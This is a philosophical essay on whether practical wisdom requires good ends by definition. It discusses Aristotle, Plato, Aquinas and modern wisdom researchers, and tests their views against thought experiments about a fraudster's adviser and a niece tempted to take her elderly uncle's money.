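# Whether practical wisdom requires good ends by definition

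## Practical wisdom, cleverness and what "good ends" could mean

Practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) is the settled ability to judge well what to do in life as a whole. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to achieve one's goals, good or bad, and concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good. The American psychologist Robert Sternberg similarly included the common good in his 1998 definition of wisdom. Other scholars disagree. The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb argues that a deeply evil person could be wise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) contrasts his view with those of Aristotle and the Stoics, the ancient school that equated wisdom with virtue.

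Suppose one adviser works for a small town and another works for a man who sells shares in a company that does not exist. Both can quickly tell what a person wants and fears, and both admit when they don't know something. Both also foresee consequences. The town's adviser warns the council that a new car park will empty the old market within a few years, and the fraud's adviser warns his client that investors who get their first payment late will start talking to one another. Each shares the client's aim and is not just working for the fee. Are both of them wise?

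Some people will say yes. The psychologist Grossmann (2024), in the encyclopedia article *Wisdom*, describes wisdom as sound judgement in complex situations and mentions intellectual humility and attention to diverse perspectives among the marks of wise people. Neither mark distinguishes the two advisers. People who call both advisers wise are using the word in a neutral sense, in which wisdom consists only of qualities of judgement, whatever ends they serve. People who do not call the fraud's adviser wise are using it in a demanding sense, in which nobody with bad ends can be wise.

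An end is what a person pursues, and means are the steps they take to reach it. Most things people aim at are a bit of both. The council wants a flood wall so that houses stay dry, and wants dry houses so that families can go on living there. The question about wisdom concerns the ultimate end in such a chain. Aristotle allowed that a person can deliberate well either without qualification or with reference to some particular end, and the fraud's adviser does the latter. Swartwood (2022), in *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom*, makes the same point with a student whose friend has cheated on an essay. Someone who knows what to do *if the aim is to avoid making the friend angry* has not yet shown practical wisdom, because a wise person also has to weigh that aim against fairness, their own well-being and the friend's character.

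### Wise about what?

The fraud's adviser may be only a specialist. Aristotle credited the sculptor Phidias with wisdom in his art, and distinguished this from being wise in general. A modern example is the wise mechanic who, as Grimm (2014) points out in *Wisdom in Theology*, may understand your car deeply and still be an indifferent father, someone you would ask about the engine and not about your life. If the fraud's adviser knows only how to run frauds, his wisdom is limited in the same way, and the puzzle goes away.

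The difficult case is a more capable adviser. Suppose the fraudster consults him about everything, including whether to marry, how much risk of prison is worth running, and when to stop. He answers as well as the town's adviser would answer the mayor, given what the client wants out of life.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is wise in general. Jason Baehr holds that people are wise only about particular subjects, and that being wise about a subject means knowing what is basic in it, seeing how the rest depends on that, and being able to apply this to new cases. If so, it is harder to explain why no one could be wise about swindling, though Baehr's own examples are weightier (physics, history, economics). Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom*, objects that people asked to name someone wise pick Confucius or Gandhi, and do not ask "wise at what?" He adds that "a wise stock analyst, but not really wise"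 makes sense, whereas "a history professor, but not really a professor" is nonsense. He concludes that the central meaning of the word is knowing how to live well and that its other uses derive from this one, much as soup is called "healthy" because of what it does for bodies. Both a wise gardener and a person who is wise about life can tell what matters more and what matters less where no formula decides it, which would also explain why "wise at logic" sounds odd.

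This is good evidence about how people talk, but a weaker argument against Baehr, who could reply that "really wise" means wise about one especially important subject, namely how to live. If so, the two views need not disagree about the advisers.

Theoretical wisdom, a deep understanding of how things are, is distinct from both practical wisdom and cleverness. Aristotle said that Thales and Anaxagoras had it but did not know what was to their own advantage. Swartwood imagines a modern counterpart, Glenda, who has mastered chemistry, physics, biology, psychology and mathematics but is casually cruel and helpless in any quarrel. Grimm denies that knowledge like hers is a separate kind of wisdom. Whether he is right does not affect the case of the advisers, since neither is known for theoretical knowledge.

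### Three claims

The sentence "wisdom requires good ends" can express a claim about a word or a claim about people. The possible positions are these:

- Good ends are part of what "wise" means. This is a claim about meaning.
- Wisdom reliably produces good ends, or good ends produce wisdom. This is a claim about cause.
- Wisdom and good ends are independent, so that knowing how wise someone is tells you nothing about what they are after.

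Scholars often mix the question of what "wisdom" means with the question of how wisdom and morality affect each other. Kachhiyapatel and Grossmann (2025), in *The moral blueprint is not necessary for STEM wisdom*, describe a debate between some philosophers and education scientists, who think morality is a necessary condition of wisdom, and social psychologists and cognitive scientists, who think features such as prosocial behaviour reinforce wise judgement or result from it. But "necessary condition" is ambiguous. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor because of what the word means, whereas oxygen is necessary for a fire because of how fires work, which has to be established by experiment.

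A definition can settle the claim about meaning, at least for whoever adopts it, but it cannot settle the claim about cause. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 of 200 people judge as well as the two advisers do, and that 80 of those 100 have good ends, against 50 of the other 100. If wisdom in the demanding sense is good judgement together with good ends, there are 80 wise people, and all of them have good ends. If only 50 of the good judges had good ends, the same rate as among everybody else, there would be 50 wise people, and all of them would still have good ends. "The wise have good ends" is true by definition in both cases, whether or not good judgement and good ends tend to go together. Even the first case would leave the direction of cause open, because decent people may take more trouble over their judgements, or a good upbringing may give people both.

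The neutral definition has the same limit. If wisdom is only good judgement, the idea of a wise villain is not contradictory, but it doesn't follow that any exist. Someone could accept this definition and still believe that people who judge well nearly always come to want decent things.

In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (2020), the psychologist Judith Glück offers three useful questions for testing any supposed component of wisdom. Can a person be wise without it? Can a person have it and not be wise? Would an intervention that increased it also increase wisdom? For "moral grounding", Glück answers no, yes and probably yes. But if moral grounding is part of wisdom by definition, increasing it adds to wisdom even if it has no effect on the other components. To learn whether it *causes* anything, one would have to measure those components separately and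 see whether humility or foresight, for example, also rose.

The disagreement about the advisers is partly verbal, since two people could agree on every fact about the fraud's adviser and differ only over what to call him. But Swartwood gives a reason to think the choice of word matters. He argues that wisdom is an ideal, something that tells us how we ought to be. If a woman called her mother wise and then added that nobody ought to want to be like that, it would be unclear whether she was talking about wisdom. This supports the demanding sense, though not decisively, because people also ought to want good health and a good memory, and villains can have both.

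### Four things "good ends" can mean

If we include good ends in the definition of practical wisdom, we still need to explain what having good ends means. There are at least four candidates, and a person could meet some without meeting others.

(a) *True beliefs about what is worth pursuing.* Grimm describes two sisters who have nursed a grudge for years out of pride. One comes to think that peace in the family matters more, while the other holds on to the grudge. Grimm says we call the first sister's change of heart wise because we think she now sees more accurately what is important. For him, wisdom requires knowing what is good or important for well-being, where one stands in relation to it, and how to get there. The fraud's adviser fails this test if he thinks that money is what life is for and that the ruin of a few hundred pensioners counts for nothing. He is then only "wise in the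 ways of men", an expert in human fears and vanities who is wrong about what matters. But he might know perfectly well that the money is not worth it, in which case he could pass.

(b) Having good ends could mean *caring about what is worth pursuing*. The adviser who knows the fraud is wrong and does not mind has (a) but lacks (b). The same is true of a colder version of the town's adviser above, who understands exactly why the market matters to people but does the work for the fee.

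(c) *Acting on it.* Swartwood's example is Athena, who knows she should take her friend to a doctor's appointment and has promised to, but would much rather stay at home and read. If she makes an excuse, she has the right belief, and perhaps the right concern, but acts wrongly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some accounts hold that the wise person lives well, while others require only a commitment or disposition to do so, since no one fully controls whether their life goes well.

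Several philosophers think (a), (b) and (c) cannot be separated this easily. Swartwood reports one view on which Athena would not even be tempted by the novel if she really saw helping as the thing to do, all things considered. Grimm is drawn to a similar view about belief. He borrows Eric Schwitzgebel's case of Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, though most of her spontaneous reactions go the other way. Schwitzgebel thinks she judges the claim true without believing it. If knowledge requires belief, and belief has to show in what one does, then the adviser who "knows" the fraud is wrong but carries on does not really know it and has only learned to say it. This would make the demanding sense much easier to defend, because anyone with true beliefs about ends would also have the right motives and conduct. A serious drawback is that "I knew I shouldn't,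 and I did it anyway" would never be literally true. Grimm does not insist on the view, and suggests that those who reject it simply add action as a separate requirement.

(d) *Extending it beyond oneself and one's group.* Grimm lists whose well-being a wise person might have in view: their own, their group's, that of all human beings, or that of all human beings including future ones. A wise person who cares only about himself strikes him as an oxymoron, as does one who would mortgage the well-being of later generations to benefit his own. He is more cautious in *Wisdom*, where he quotes the naturalist Jane Goodall on indigenous peoples who weigh a decision's effects seven generations ahead, but does not settle whether she is right that wisdom demands this. He also says that the common good, which Sternberg refers to, does not obviously come to mind when one thinks about wisdom, though he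 thinks the wise person's concern for what is good can explain the reference. Aristotle reports a contrary opinion, common in his time, that the practically wise man minds his own interests and that politicians are busybodies. He answers that perhaps one's own good cannot exist without a household and a form of government.

Meaning (d) is also hard to apply to the town's adviser. Suppose she knows that her flood wall keeps the town dry by sending the water into the village downstream. She correctly believes that dry houses are worth having, cares about having them, and acts on that belief. Whether her ends are good in this sense depends on whether the village's interests count too.

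The two sides are also closer on one point than their slogans suggest. Whitcomb denies that the wise must be good but requires them to know how to live well, so he keeps much of meaning (a) and gives up the rest. His definition belongs with the neutral sense, since a person can know what is worth pursuing and still pursue something else.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical arguments show what follows from given premises. For instance, if grasping what one ought to do includes the motive to do it, then nobody can have (a) without (b), but this conclusion depends on whether the premise is true. Imagined cases, such as the two advisers, test whether a definition fits the way people use the word. They can show whether a wise villain is a contradiction, but not how common such people are.

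Researchers can build their own values into their definitions. *Wisdom and value orientations* begins from this worry. It identifies two values in psychologists' accounts of wisdom, care for people in need and tolerance of other worldviews. It notes that these are close to care and fairness, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt complained his colleagues had long treated as the whole of morality.

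Surveys record what people mean by "wisdom", or what they think they mean. The International Wisdom Summit (2021) gave a ten-minute questionnaire to scholars in psychology, moral philosophy, education and cognitive science, though according to the report, the results do not cover the opinions of everyone in the field. Even a perfect survey could not settle the causal claim, because a thousand scholars who agree that wise people are good may only be agreeing about what the word means.

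Testing for a causal link between good reasoning and good ends requires studies that measure how people reason and, separately, what they pursue or do. Such measurement is difficult. Swartwood imagines two people deciding about an abortion who consider other perspectives and search for compromise to the same degree but reach opposite conclusions. A scale that scores only the reasoning would rate them equally wise. Swartwood argues that existing measures may pick out some prerequisites of practical wisdom without measuring practical wisdom itself. If he is right, a study that found no link between high scores and good conduct would count against a link between those prerequisites and good conduct. A defender of the demanding sense of practical wisdom could accept that result without changing their view.

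## Aristotle's argument that no one can be wise without being good

Aristotle argued for the demanding sense of wisdom, and most of his argument fits into two short chapters at the end of *Book 6* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. They start from a doubt about whether practical wisdom is any use. A good person already does what is just and decent, so knowing about it seems to add nothing. Someone who isn't good could take a wise friend's advice, just as people who want to be healthy see a doctor and don't study medicine themselves. Aristotle replies that nobody is in either position. A person who is good in the full sense already has wisdom, and a person who follows good advice without being good does the right things, but not as a good person does them. (Some translators write "prudence" for *phronesis* where others write "practical wisdom".)

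### From cleverness to wisdom

In chapter 12, Aristotle reasons as follows:

1. Cleverness is the power to take the steps that lead to a target one has set, and to hit it. Any target will do.
2. People praise cleverness when the target is noble and call it villainy when the target is bad.
3. Nobody can be practically wise without this power, but having it does not make a person wise.
4. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about the end, of the form "since the best thing is such-and-such".
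5. The true premise of this kind is evident only to a good person, because vice distorts people's view of where action should start.
6. So nobody can be practically wise without being good.

The fraud's adviser and the town's adviser both have the ability Aristotle calls cleverness. He would praise it in the town's adviser and call it villainy in the fraud's. He would also deny that someone is wise who wants the best for everybody but never manages to bring it about.

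The conclusion follows only if a wise person has to start from a true premise. Aristotle includes this requirement in his definition in chapter 5, where he calls practical wisdom a true and reasoned capacity to act with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. But his claim that vice hides the truth is about how people's minds work, and someone could accept his definition and reject this claim.

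Chapter 5 also explains that pleasure and pain spoil judgements about what to do, though not every judgement. A glutton can still tell whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. But judging what to do depends on seeing what is worth acting for, and someone ruined by pleasure or pain no longer sees it. Aristotle finds this idea in the Greek word for temperance, *sophrosune*, which he takes to mean something that preserves *phronesis*.

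### One piece of reasoning, two starting points

A practical syllogism joins a premise about what is worth pursuing to a premise about the situation, and ends in an action. Suppose Ruth looks after the bank account of an elderly uncle who has begun to forget things. She notices that he signs whatever she puts in front of him. What she should do about this depends on where she starts:

| | Good starting premise | Corrupt starting premise |
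|---|---|---|
| What is best | My uncle should live in comfort and keep control of his money | I should end up with as much of his money as I can |
| The situation | He signs whatever I put in front of him | He signs whatever I put in front of him |
| What to do | Read each paper aloud to him, with a neighbour in the room | Put a transfer form in among the gas bills |

Ruth observes the same thing in both cases and makes no logical error in either. The corrupt version may take more cleverness, since she has to think about the bank's checks and what the neighbour will notice. Aristotle says that, for the sake of argument, the starting premise can be whatever we please, so the form of the reasoning doesn't rule out the theft.

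The mistake is in the premise "the best thing is to end up with his money," which Aristotle treats as something a person can be wrong about. Ruth is like someone who calculates perfectly from a false postulate. Aristotle compares conduct to mathematics in this way in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which is also part of his other major work on ethics, the *Eudemian Ethics*. In Anthony Kenny's translation of the *Eudemian Ethics* (2011), Aristotle says that the purpose of an action plays the role in conduct that postulates play in mathematics, and that we learn neither by reasoning. On his view, virtue preserves the right purpose and vice corrupts it.

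A real Ruth would probably tell herself that she has earned her uncle's money, after all those Sundays, or that he would want her to have it, rather than that having it is the best thing. This fits quite well with Aristotle's claim that vice is unaware of itself. On his account, Ruth would not feel that she was doing wrong and getting away with it.

### The schemer who succeeds

Aristotle had already met a version of this problem in chapter 9 of *Book 6*, where he asks what it is to deliberate well. He says it is a kind of correct thinking. It differs from knowledge because someone who deliberates is still searching, and from guesswork because people guess quickly and deliberate slowly. But a clever bad person who works out how to get what he wants has also, in a way, deliberated correctly, though he "will have attained for himself a great evil". Since people think of having deliberated well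 as a good thing, Aristotle concludes that deliberating well means reasoning correctly towards something good.

Aristotle adds that a good result is not enough for good deliberation. Suppose Ruth moves her uncle's savings because she thinks the bank is about to fail. The bank is sound, but a thief had the old account number, so the move saves the money. Ruth has done what she ought to have done, but Aristotle does not count this as good deliberation because she acted on a false belief.

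The argument about the bad person is weaker than it looks. Someone who uses "wise" in the neutral sense can agree that the ability to deliberate well is a good thing but reply that villains can have it too, just as they can have good health or a good memory. To block this reply, Aristotle needs this ability to have good results whenever a person exercises it, which is the point at issue.

Aristotle's argument also depends on the words "for himself". On his view, the evil falls on Ruth as well as on her uncle, but many people would say that Ruth has benefited. Aristotle answers in Book 8 of the *Eudemian Ethics* that wealth and power are naturally good, but that an unjust person benefits no more from them than a sick person does from a healthy person's diet. The comparison would be more persuasive if he explained what wealth does to an unjust person. Without that explanation, the claim that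 Ruth has harmed herself already assumes that a life of taking other people's money is bad for the person who lives it.

### People who know better

A person can fall short of goodness through weakness of will as well as vice. The weak-willed person (the *akratic*) decides rightly and then gives in to desire. In chapter 10 of Book 7, Aristotle says that such a person can be clever but not wise, because wisdom and moral virtue go together, as he has already argued, and because a wise person must also act on what they know. He compares the weak-willed person to a city that passes all the right decrees and has good laws but never applies them, and the wicked person to a city that applies its laws, which are bad.

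This causes trouble for the argument about vice and blindness. In chapter 8 of the same book, Aristotle says that the weak-willed person's first principle "remains safe and sound". Passion stops him doing what he should, but it does not convince him that he should do something else, and afterwards he regrets it. If so, a person who isn't fully good can still see what is worth pursuing, and he lacks wisdom because he doesn't act on what he sees. Aristotle softens the difficulty by comparing the weak-willed person to someone asleep or drunk, who has knowledge but isn't using it. But Aristotle has still moved from what a wise person knows to what a wise person does.

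The strong-willed person is harder to exclude. Suppose Ruth wants her uncle's money every time she opens the file, but each time she puts the papers in order and goes home. She knows what is best and she does it. Many readers think Aristotle would still deny that she is wise, because he says wisdom requires virtue and a virtuous person would not have these desires.

Coope (2012) asks, *Why does Aristotle Think that Ethical Virtue is Required for Practical Wisdom?* Wisdom belongs to the reasoning part of the soul, so a good answer has to show that Ruth's temptations reveal a fault in her reason and not just in her appetites. Coope's answer is that Ruth, like anyone who is merely self-controlled, lacks a pleasure in acting well that belongs to reason itself. But Coope sees that someone could feel this pleasure and still have bad appetites. Would that person be wise without being virtuous? Coope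 suggests some ways Aristotle might reply.

Aristotle also gives some evidence for calling the strong-willed Ruth wise. He says that self-control is good, and he never treats it as a reason for lacking wisdom, as he does weakness of will. In Book 8 of the *Eudemian Ethics* he remarks that wisdom in the reasoning part of the soul makes an intemperate appetite act temperately, and that this is what self-control seems to be. If this is his own view, he requires a wise person to have good aims and actions but allows some unruly feelings. That would make the thesis much easier to believe, since otherwise hardly anyone has ever been wise.

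### Whether anyone can misuse wisdom

A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose, to make a child laugh, is a better pianist than one who can't help it. Aristotle observes that the reverse is true of practical wisdom, so someone who makes a mess of their life on purpose is not wiser than someone who does it by accident.

He takes this further in the first chapter of Book 8 of the *Eudemian Ethics*. We can use an eye to see normally or squint to see double, and we can even sell it or eat it. Similarly, a person who knows how to spell can use that knowledge to misspell a word deliberately. If justice were a kind of knowledge, a person could use it to commit injustice, which Aristotle thinks is impossible. If practical wisdom were knowledge of that sort, a person could use it to act foolishly.

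Aristotle argues that wisdom, unlike a skill, cannot be misused. When people misuse a skill, something above the skill directs the misuse. A doctor who poisons a patient for an inheritance uses her medical knowledge for a purpose that medicine did not supply. But wisdom is about life as a whole, and nothing above it can direct its misuse. A person who uses his knowledge of good marriage advice to give an enemy the worst possible advice may seem to be misusing wisdom. But his decision that ruining an enemy is worth the trouble is itself a decision about how to live, which is what wisdom is for. If he got that decision wrong, he lacked wisdom and so could not have misused it.

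This is a better argument than the one from successful scheming, because it gives a reason why wisdom should differ from spelling or medicine. It still depends on the assumption that whoever judges well about life as a whole will be governed by that judgement. Aristotle considers the objection that appetite might overrule it. He replies that if bad appetites could turn wisdom into folly, good appetites should be able to turn folly into wisdom, which would be very odd. But plenty of things work in one direction only. Drink makes people drive worse, but a bad driver does not become good by staying sober. Aristotle himself notes that intemperance can spoil a person's knowledge of medicine while temperance can't supply it. He answers that virtue as a whole has a greater power than vice, since a just person can do whatever an unjust one can, but it is hard to see how this meets the objection.

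The Greek text of this chapter is in poor condition. In Kenny's version, Aristotle ends by saying that wisdom and good dispositions go "hand in hand", whereas in H. Rackham's translation of *Eudemian Ethics Book 8* (1981) he says that people are wise and good simultaneously. In both, he concludes that Socrates was right that nothing is stronger than wisdom but wrong that wisdom is a science. Combining this chapter with the *Nicomachean* argument needs some care, because Wolt (2022), in *Phronêsis and Kalokagathia in Eudemian Ethics VIII.3*, argues that Aristotle uses a broader notion of practical wisdom in the *Nicomachean Ethics* than in the *Eudemian*.

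### The circle

In chapter 13 of Book 6, Aristotle adds that nobody can be good in the strict sense without wisdom, just as nobody can be wise without moral virtue. Together these claims seem to make it impossible to acquire either, because a person would need a good character before she could see what is best, and would need to see what is best before she could have a good character.

Aristotle's solution is what he calls natural virtue. Some people are fair, brave or self-controlled from birth. Children and wild animals have these traits too, but without understanding the traits do harm. He compares someone who has them without understanding to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily. Suppose that Ruth's brother Tom has been generous since he was a boy, and keeps lending money to a friend who gambles. He means well but is making things worse. In time he notices where the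 loans go and starts paying the friend's rent directly. His generosity has changed too, because he now wants the friend to be all right, whereas before he mostly wanted to say yes. Aristotle says that when a naturally good person acquires understanding, natural virtue becomes full virtue. Natural virtue is related to full virtue much as cleverness is related to wisdom.

So neither wisdom nor virtue has to be complete before the other can begin. Tom starts with a kind disposition and ordinary intelligence, and each improves the other. This is a sensible account of how people learn, and it explains how anyone gets started.

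A second puzzle remains, which is how to tell whose judgments are correct. Vogler (2023), in *Aquinas on Practical Wisdom*, points out that correct practical knowledge seems to be measured by right desire, and right desire by correct practical knowledge. Tom's childhood doesn't tell us which of his later views are improvements. Aristotle answers that the good person sees what is best, but people who are wrong also think they see it. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he takes it for granted that a slave should live with reference to his master. He would presumably have counted many slave owners as good men, and they found this view of slavery perfectly evident. If vicious people don't know they are vicious, looking inward can't settle who is right. Vogler explains that Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, looked for a firmer standard in an account of human nature.

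Chapter 13 also implies that an honest man who is a coward is not wise, and strictly speaking not honest either, which is hard to accept. Natural virtues can come separately, so that one child is brave and another is fair, but wisdom brings all the full virtues with it. Aristotle has a point, since a man's honesty isn't worth much if he lies whenever he is frightened. But a man who is a coward only about heights might still be honest.

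Aristotle's claim that no one can be wise without being good may be contingent rather than true by definition. In *The unity of the virtues in Aristotle, in Alexander of Aphrodisias, and in the Byzantine commentators*, Sharples distinguishes the view that the virtues are all one thing from the view he discusses in connection with this chapter, on which they are different things but nobody has some without the others. On this second view, their occurring together is a contingent fact, though no doubt one with an explanation. If the link between wisdom and good character is of the same sort, then "no one is wise without being good" is more like "there is no fire without oxygen" than "no bachelor is married", and it would be open to counterexamples.

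### Does wisdom choose the ends?

Aristotle says in chapter 12 that virtue makes us aim at the right target and wisdom makes us do what leads to it, and he says almost the same at the end of chapter 13. Taken at face value, these passages imply that our ends come from character, and wisdom is only the ability to work out how to reach them. Scholars call this a Humean view, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, because it restricts practical reason to finding means.

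Other passages point the opposite way. At the end of chapter 9, Aristotle describes deliberating well as correctness about what leads to the goal "of which prudence is the true apprehension". This phrase could mean that prudence apprehends the goal, or that it apprehends what leads to the goal.

*Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (Moss 2011) defends the face-value reading, which some scholars held in the late nineteenth century but which later fell out of favour. Moss argues that the goal comes from the non-rational part of the soul, once good habits have trained it. Children who grow up taking pleasure in fair dealing come to find it good through that pleasure, not by reflecting on what happiness is. Defenders of this reading can also cite Aristotle's remark in Book 3 that we do not deliberate about ends. Their opponents think that wisdom does determine ends. Some argue that Moss conflates two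 senses of "goal". It can mean happiness in general, which nobody chooses, or a particular aim, such as keeping an uncle in his own home, which someone has to work out.

This dispute affects how we should judge the fraud's adviser. If we grasp ends through wisdom, then his bad ends are a failure of his reason, and he is a worse thinker than he appears. If we get our ends from character, he may reason as well as anybody, and the fault is in how he learned to feel. Aristotle could still say that he is mistaken, because on Moss's account trained feeling is a way of perceiving what is good. But someone might then reasonably object that the adviser has all of a wise person's reasoning, and that Aristotle refuses to call him wise because of something other than his reasoning.

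*Reason in Action in Aristotle* offers a third reading, which begins from the doubt about whether wisdom is useful. If wisdom only found the means to good ends, a person with good ends could ask a wise friend for the means, and Aristotle would not have resolved the doubt. This reading therefore rejects the idea that virtue and wisdom have entirely separate jobs. Aristotle does say in chapter 12 that virtue makes our decisions right, but at the end of chapter 13 he says that no decision is right without both wisdom and virtue, so the two can have different tasks and still depend on each other.

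On this "executive" reading, wisdom also includes skill in carrying decisions out. In the paper's example, a woman decides to offer money to her brother, who is out of work and proud. She still has to judge whether to raise it at his house, which words to avoid, and whether to take him to lunch first. Doctors have to make judgements like these too, so something more must set wisdom apart from medicine. The paper explains the difference by comparing speaking Spanish with imitating its sounds. A perfect mimic makes the same noises as a Spanish speaker but isn't speaking Spanish, because the noises don't express any knowledge of the language. Similarly, someone who helps her brother because she wants to avoid gossip may do exactly what a generous sister would do, but her act isn't generous. Only a person who grasps why helping is a fine thing can act from that grasp. Nobody can act generously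 on a friend's instructions alone, whereas a patient can recover by taking the right pill without knowing how it works.

This explains well why good advice is no substitute for wisdom, but it does less to show that the fraud's adviser can't be wise. He is not trying to act generously, and it would not trouble him to hear that he had failed to. To exclude him, the executive reading still needs Aristotle's claim that only good people grasp what is fine, so it has the same weak point as the other readings.

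### What the argument depends on

All of these readings require that a person can be right or wrong about ends. If "the best thing is to end up with his money" is no more true or false than a preference for tea, then there is no truth about ends that vice could prevent Ruth from seeing. Her reasoning about the transfer form is then as good as her reasoning about reading the papers aloud, and when we call only the careful Ruth wise, we are saying which end we approve of.

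Some ends could still be criticized. Ruth may want the money because she wrongly believes it will make Tom respect her. She may want two things that she can't have together, or something she would stop wanting if she knew what it was like. A good judge of life would give up ends like these, and would probably lose a fair number of bad ends as a result. But these criticisms would not apply to a villain whose aims were consistent and well informed. Aristotle's own description of vice makes this villain easy to imagine, since he says that a thoroughly self-indulgent person stands by his choice and has no regrets. Such a villain need not have any inner conflict, so the claim that he is mistaken has to rest entirely on some ends being really better than others.

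The argument also assumes that vice blinds people to good ends, when it might only turn them towards bad ones. Ruth, for example, might know that her uncle's comfort matters more than her having his money, and still calmly take it, without being overcome by desire or deceiving herself. Aristotle's account has no place for her, because his weak-willed person knows better but loses a struggle, and his vicious person believes he is acting rightly. Philosophers have since used people like her in thought experiments.

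Aristotle could reply that Ruth doesn't really know it, and has only learned to say it. Otherwise he would have to rely on his remark that a wise person acts on what they know. That would still exclude Ruth, but only because of how she acts, and she might understand what matters as well as the town adviser does. Wisdom would then require good ends because of how Aristotle uses the word "wise", and the requirement would no longer show that the wicked are missing something.

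An intermediate position is probably the most plausible one to take from these chapters. People who do wrong often come to believe convenient things, like the Ruth who thinks she has earned the money. If vice tends to cloud judgement but does not always do so, wicked people will usually be unwise, though there may be exceptions. This is weaker than the conclusion Aristotle wanted, that it is impossible to be wise without being good.

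## How other philosophers divided wisdom from prudence and craft

Aristotle's teacher, Plato, had already noticed that bad people can plan well. In Book 7 of the *Republic*, he describes a clever rogue who sees exactly how to get what he is after but uses his sight for evil, which makes him "mischievous in proportion to his cleverness". The fraud's adviser is a rogue of this kind, and fewer pensioners would lose their savings if he were less clever.

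Plato blames eating, drinking and similar pleasures, which he compares to lead weights that people carry from birth and that drag their gaze downwards. If someone had cut the weights off when the rogue was young, he could have turned the same sharp eye on better things. Aristotle also writes of an eye of the soul, but says that it develops fully only with the help of virtue, so he would say there is something wrong with the rogue's eyesight. Plato's picture makes it easier to believe that the rogue thinks as well as anyone and merely has bad aims.

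In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks which qualities always do a person good. Boldness, temperance and intelligence can all do harm without sense to guide them. He argues that everything the soul undertakes ends in happiness if wisdom guides it, and in the opposite if folly does. Since virtue must always be beneficial, and the soul's other qualities are neither helpful nor harmful in themselves, Socrates concludes that virtue is wisdom.

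Plato counts intelligence among the qualities that can do harm, so he can't think that wisdom is just a lot of intelligence. But he tests for wisdom by asking whether things end in happiness, and his examples concern the happiness of the person who acts. If the fraudster dies rich, contented and at home, his adviser seems to have guided him well by this test. To deny that the adviser is wise, Plato needs a claim he argues for elsewhere, that unjust people can't be happy.

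### Aquinas's three kinds of prudence

Aquinas put the question directly in the *Summa Theologiae*, in an article called *Whether prudence can be in sinners?* According to *Aquinas on Good Sense*, "wisdom" is a closer translation of his Latin word, *prudentia*, than "prudence", which now mostly means caution and canniness.

He had authorities on both sides. In Luke's gospel, Christ says that the children of this world are more prudent in their generation than the children of light, which suggests that sinners can be prudent. Aristotle says that nobody can be prudent without being good. Aquinas kept both statements by distinguishing three things that people call prudence:

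- *False prudence* is skill in arranging the means to a bad end that looks good to the person pursuing it. People speak of "a good robber", and in the same way they could speak of a prudent one, because he is good at working out how to rob. Only sinners have this.
- *Imperfect prudence* is real prudence with something missing. A merchant or a ship's captain may plan well for a good end that covers only part of life. Good and bad people can both have this sort. Or a person may deliberate and judge well, even about life as a whole, and then fail to tell himself effectively to act. Aquinas says that only the wicked are like this.
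- *Complete prudence* is deliberating well, judging well and acting on the judgement, all with a view to the good end of one's whole life. No sinner has it, and Aquinas says that it alone is prudence without qualification.

This answer is more informative than a plain "no." If the fraud's adviser is also a good sailor, Aquinas can call him truly prudent at sea and falsely prudent in business. Unlike Aristotle, he can also account for the Ruth who knows better and calmly takes her uncle's money anyway. She has judged correctly about life but has not acted on that judgment, so for Aquinas her prudence is true but imperfect. This is a real concession to people who think a villain could be wise, because it allows a bad person to be right about what matters.

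The concession is hard to reconcile with a reply Aquinas gives in the same article. He considers the objection that sinners can have faith, which is better than prudence, so they should be able to have prudence too. He replies that faith consists in knowledge alone, whereas prudence also involves right desire, partly because people judge ends correctly through good moral habits. If so, it is unclear how a wicked person can judge correctly about life as a whole. Aquinas may mean only that *complete* prudence needs those habits, but he doesn't say where the wicked person's good judgement comes from.

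His other reason is that prudence directs action, and people direct themselves rightly only if their desires are right. A captain who plots the correct course but never gives the order has not done a captain's job. This is a fair reason to think that prudence involves more than knowledge. Someone who uses "wise" in the neutral sense could still reply that plotting the course was the wise part, and that giving the order takes resolve rather than wisdom.

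Aquinas also noticed that the meanings of "prudence" and "wisdom" change with what people add to them. In *Vices opposed to prudence by way of resemblance*, in the *Summa*, he says that "justice" and "temperance" are always words of praise, because being good is part of what they mean. "Prudence" comes from a word for foreseeing, and people can foresee evil things too. Used alone it is praise, but with an addition, as in "prudence of the flesh", it can name a sin. Similarly, he calls one evil kind of wisdom "worldly", and *Summa Th. II-II EN Qu.46* contrasts it with the "good folly" of people who care nothing for worldly things. In Aquinas's vocabulary, then, a villain can be worldly-wise but not simply wise, which is close to Grimm's remark that someone can be a wise stock analyst but not really wise.

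He considers why nobody speaks of the prudence of the devil. He answers that prudence aims at something attractive, whereas the devil tempts by suggestion and doesn't offer himself as the attraction. He also allows another answer, that there is such a prudence, because the Letter of James mentions a wisdom that is "earthly, sensual and devilish".

How bad an end is depends partly on its place in a person's life. Aquinas's example is care for the body. Someone who is careful about food to stay healthy does nothing wrong. Someone who is too fond of a certain pleasure and takes some trouble to get it commits a minor sin. Someone who makes bodily pleasure the purpose of his whole life commits a grave sin. All three might plan their meals with equal skill, but they are judged by the final end their planning serves.

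Aquinas did not think that last end was private. *Treatise on Prudence*, a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, explains that he thought prudence concerned governing other people towards the common good as well as governing oneself. He therefore had a reason to expect the town's adviser to think about the village downstream, though this depends on which community she is supposed to govern.

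### Good ends and dishonest means

Aquinas thought that practical wisdom requires good means as well as good ends. He compares mistakes about action with two mistakes in reasoning: starting from false premises that look true, and being led to a false conclusion that looks true. Similarly, a person can pursue an end that only seems good, which he calls prudence of the flesh, or use false and counterfeit means, which he calls craftiness (*astutia*). He considers craftiness a sin even if the end is good.

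Suppose Ruth wants to protect her uncle from people who would cheat him. She knows he would be insulted if she asked for a neighbour to be present when he signs things, so she tells him, falsely, that the bank now requires it. Her end is good, she believes the right things about it, and she cares about him. Aquinas would call this craftiness, which he considers opposed to prudence, but many people would call it wise. They disagree about her means, so a definition that mentions only ends can't settle the question.

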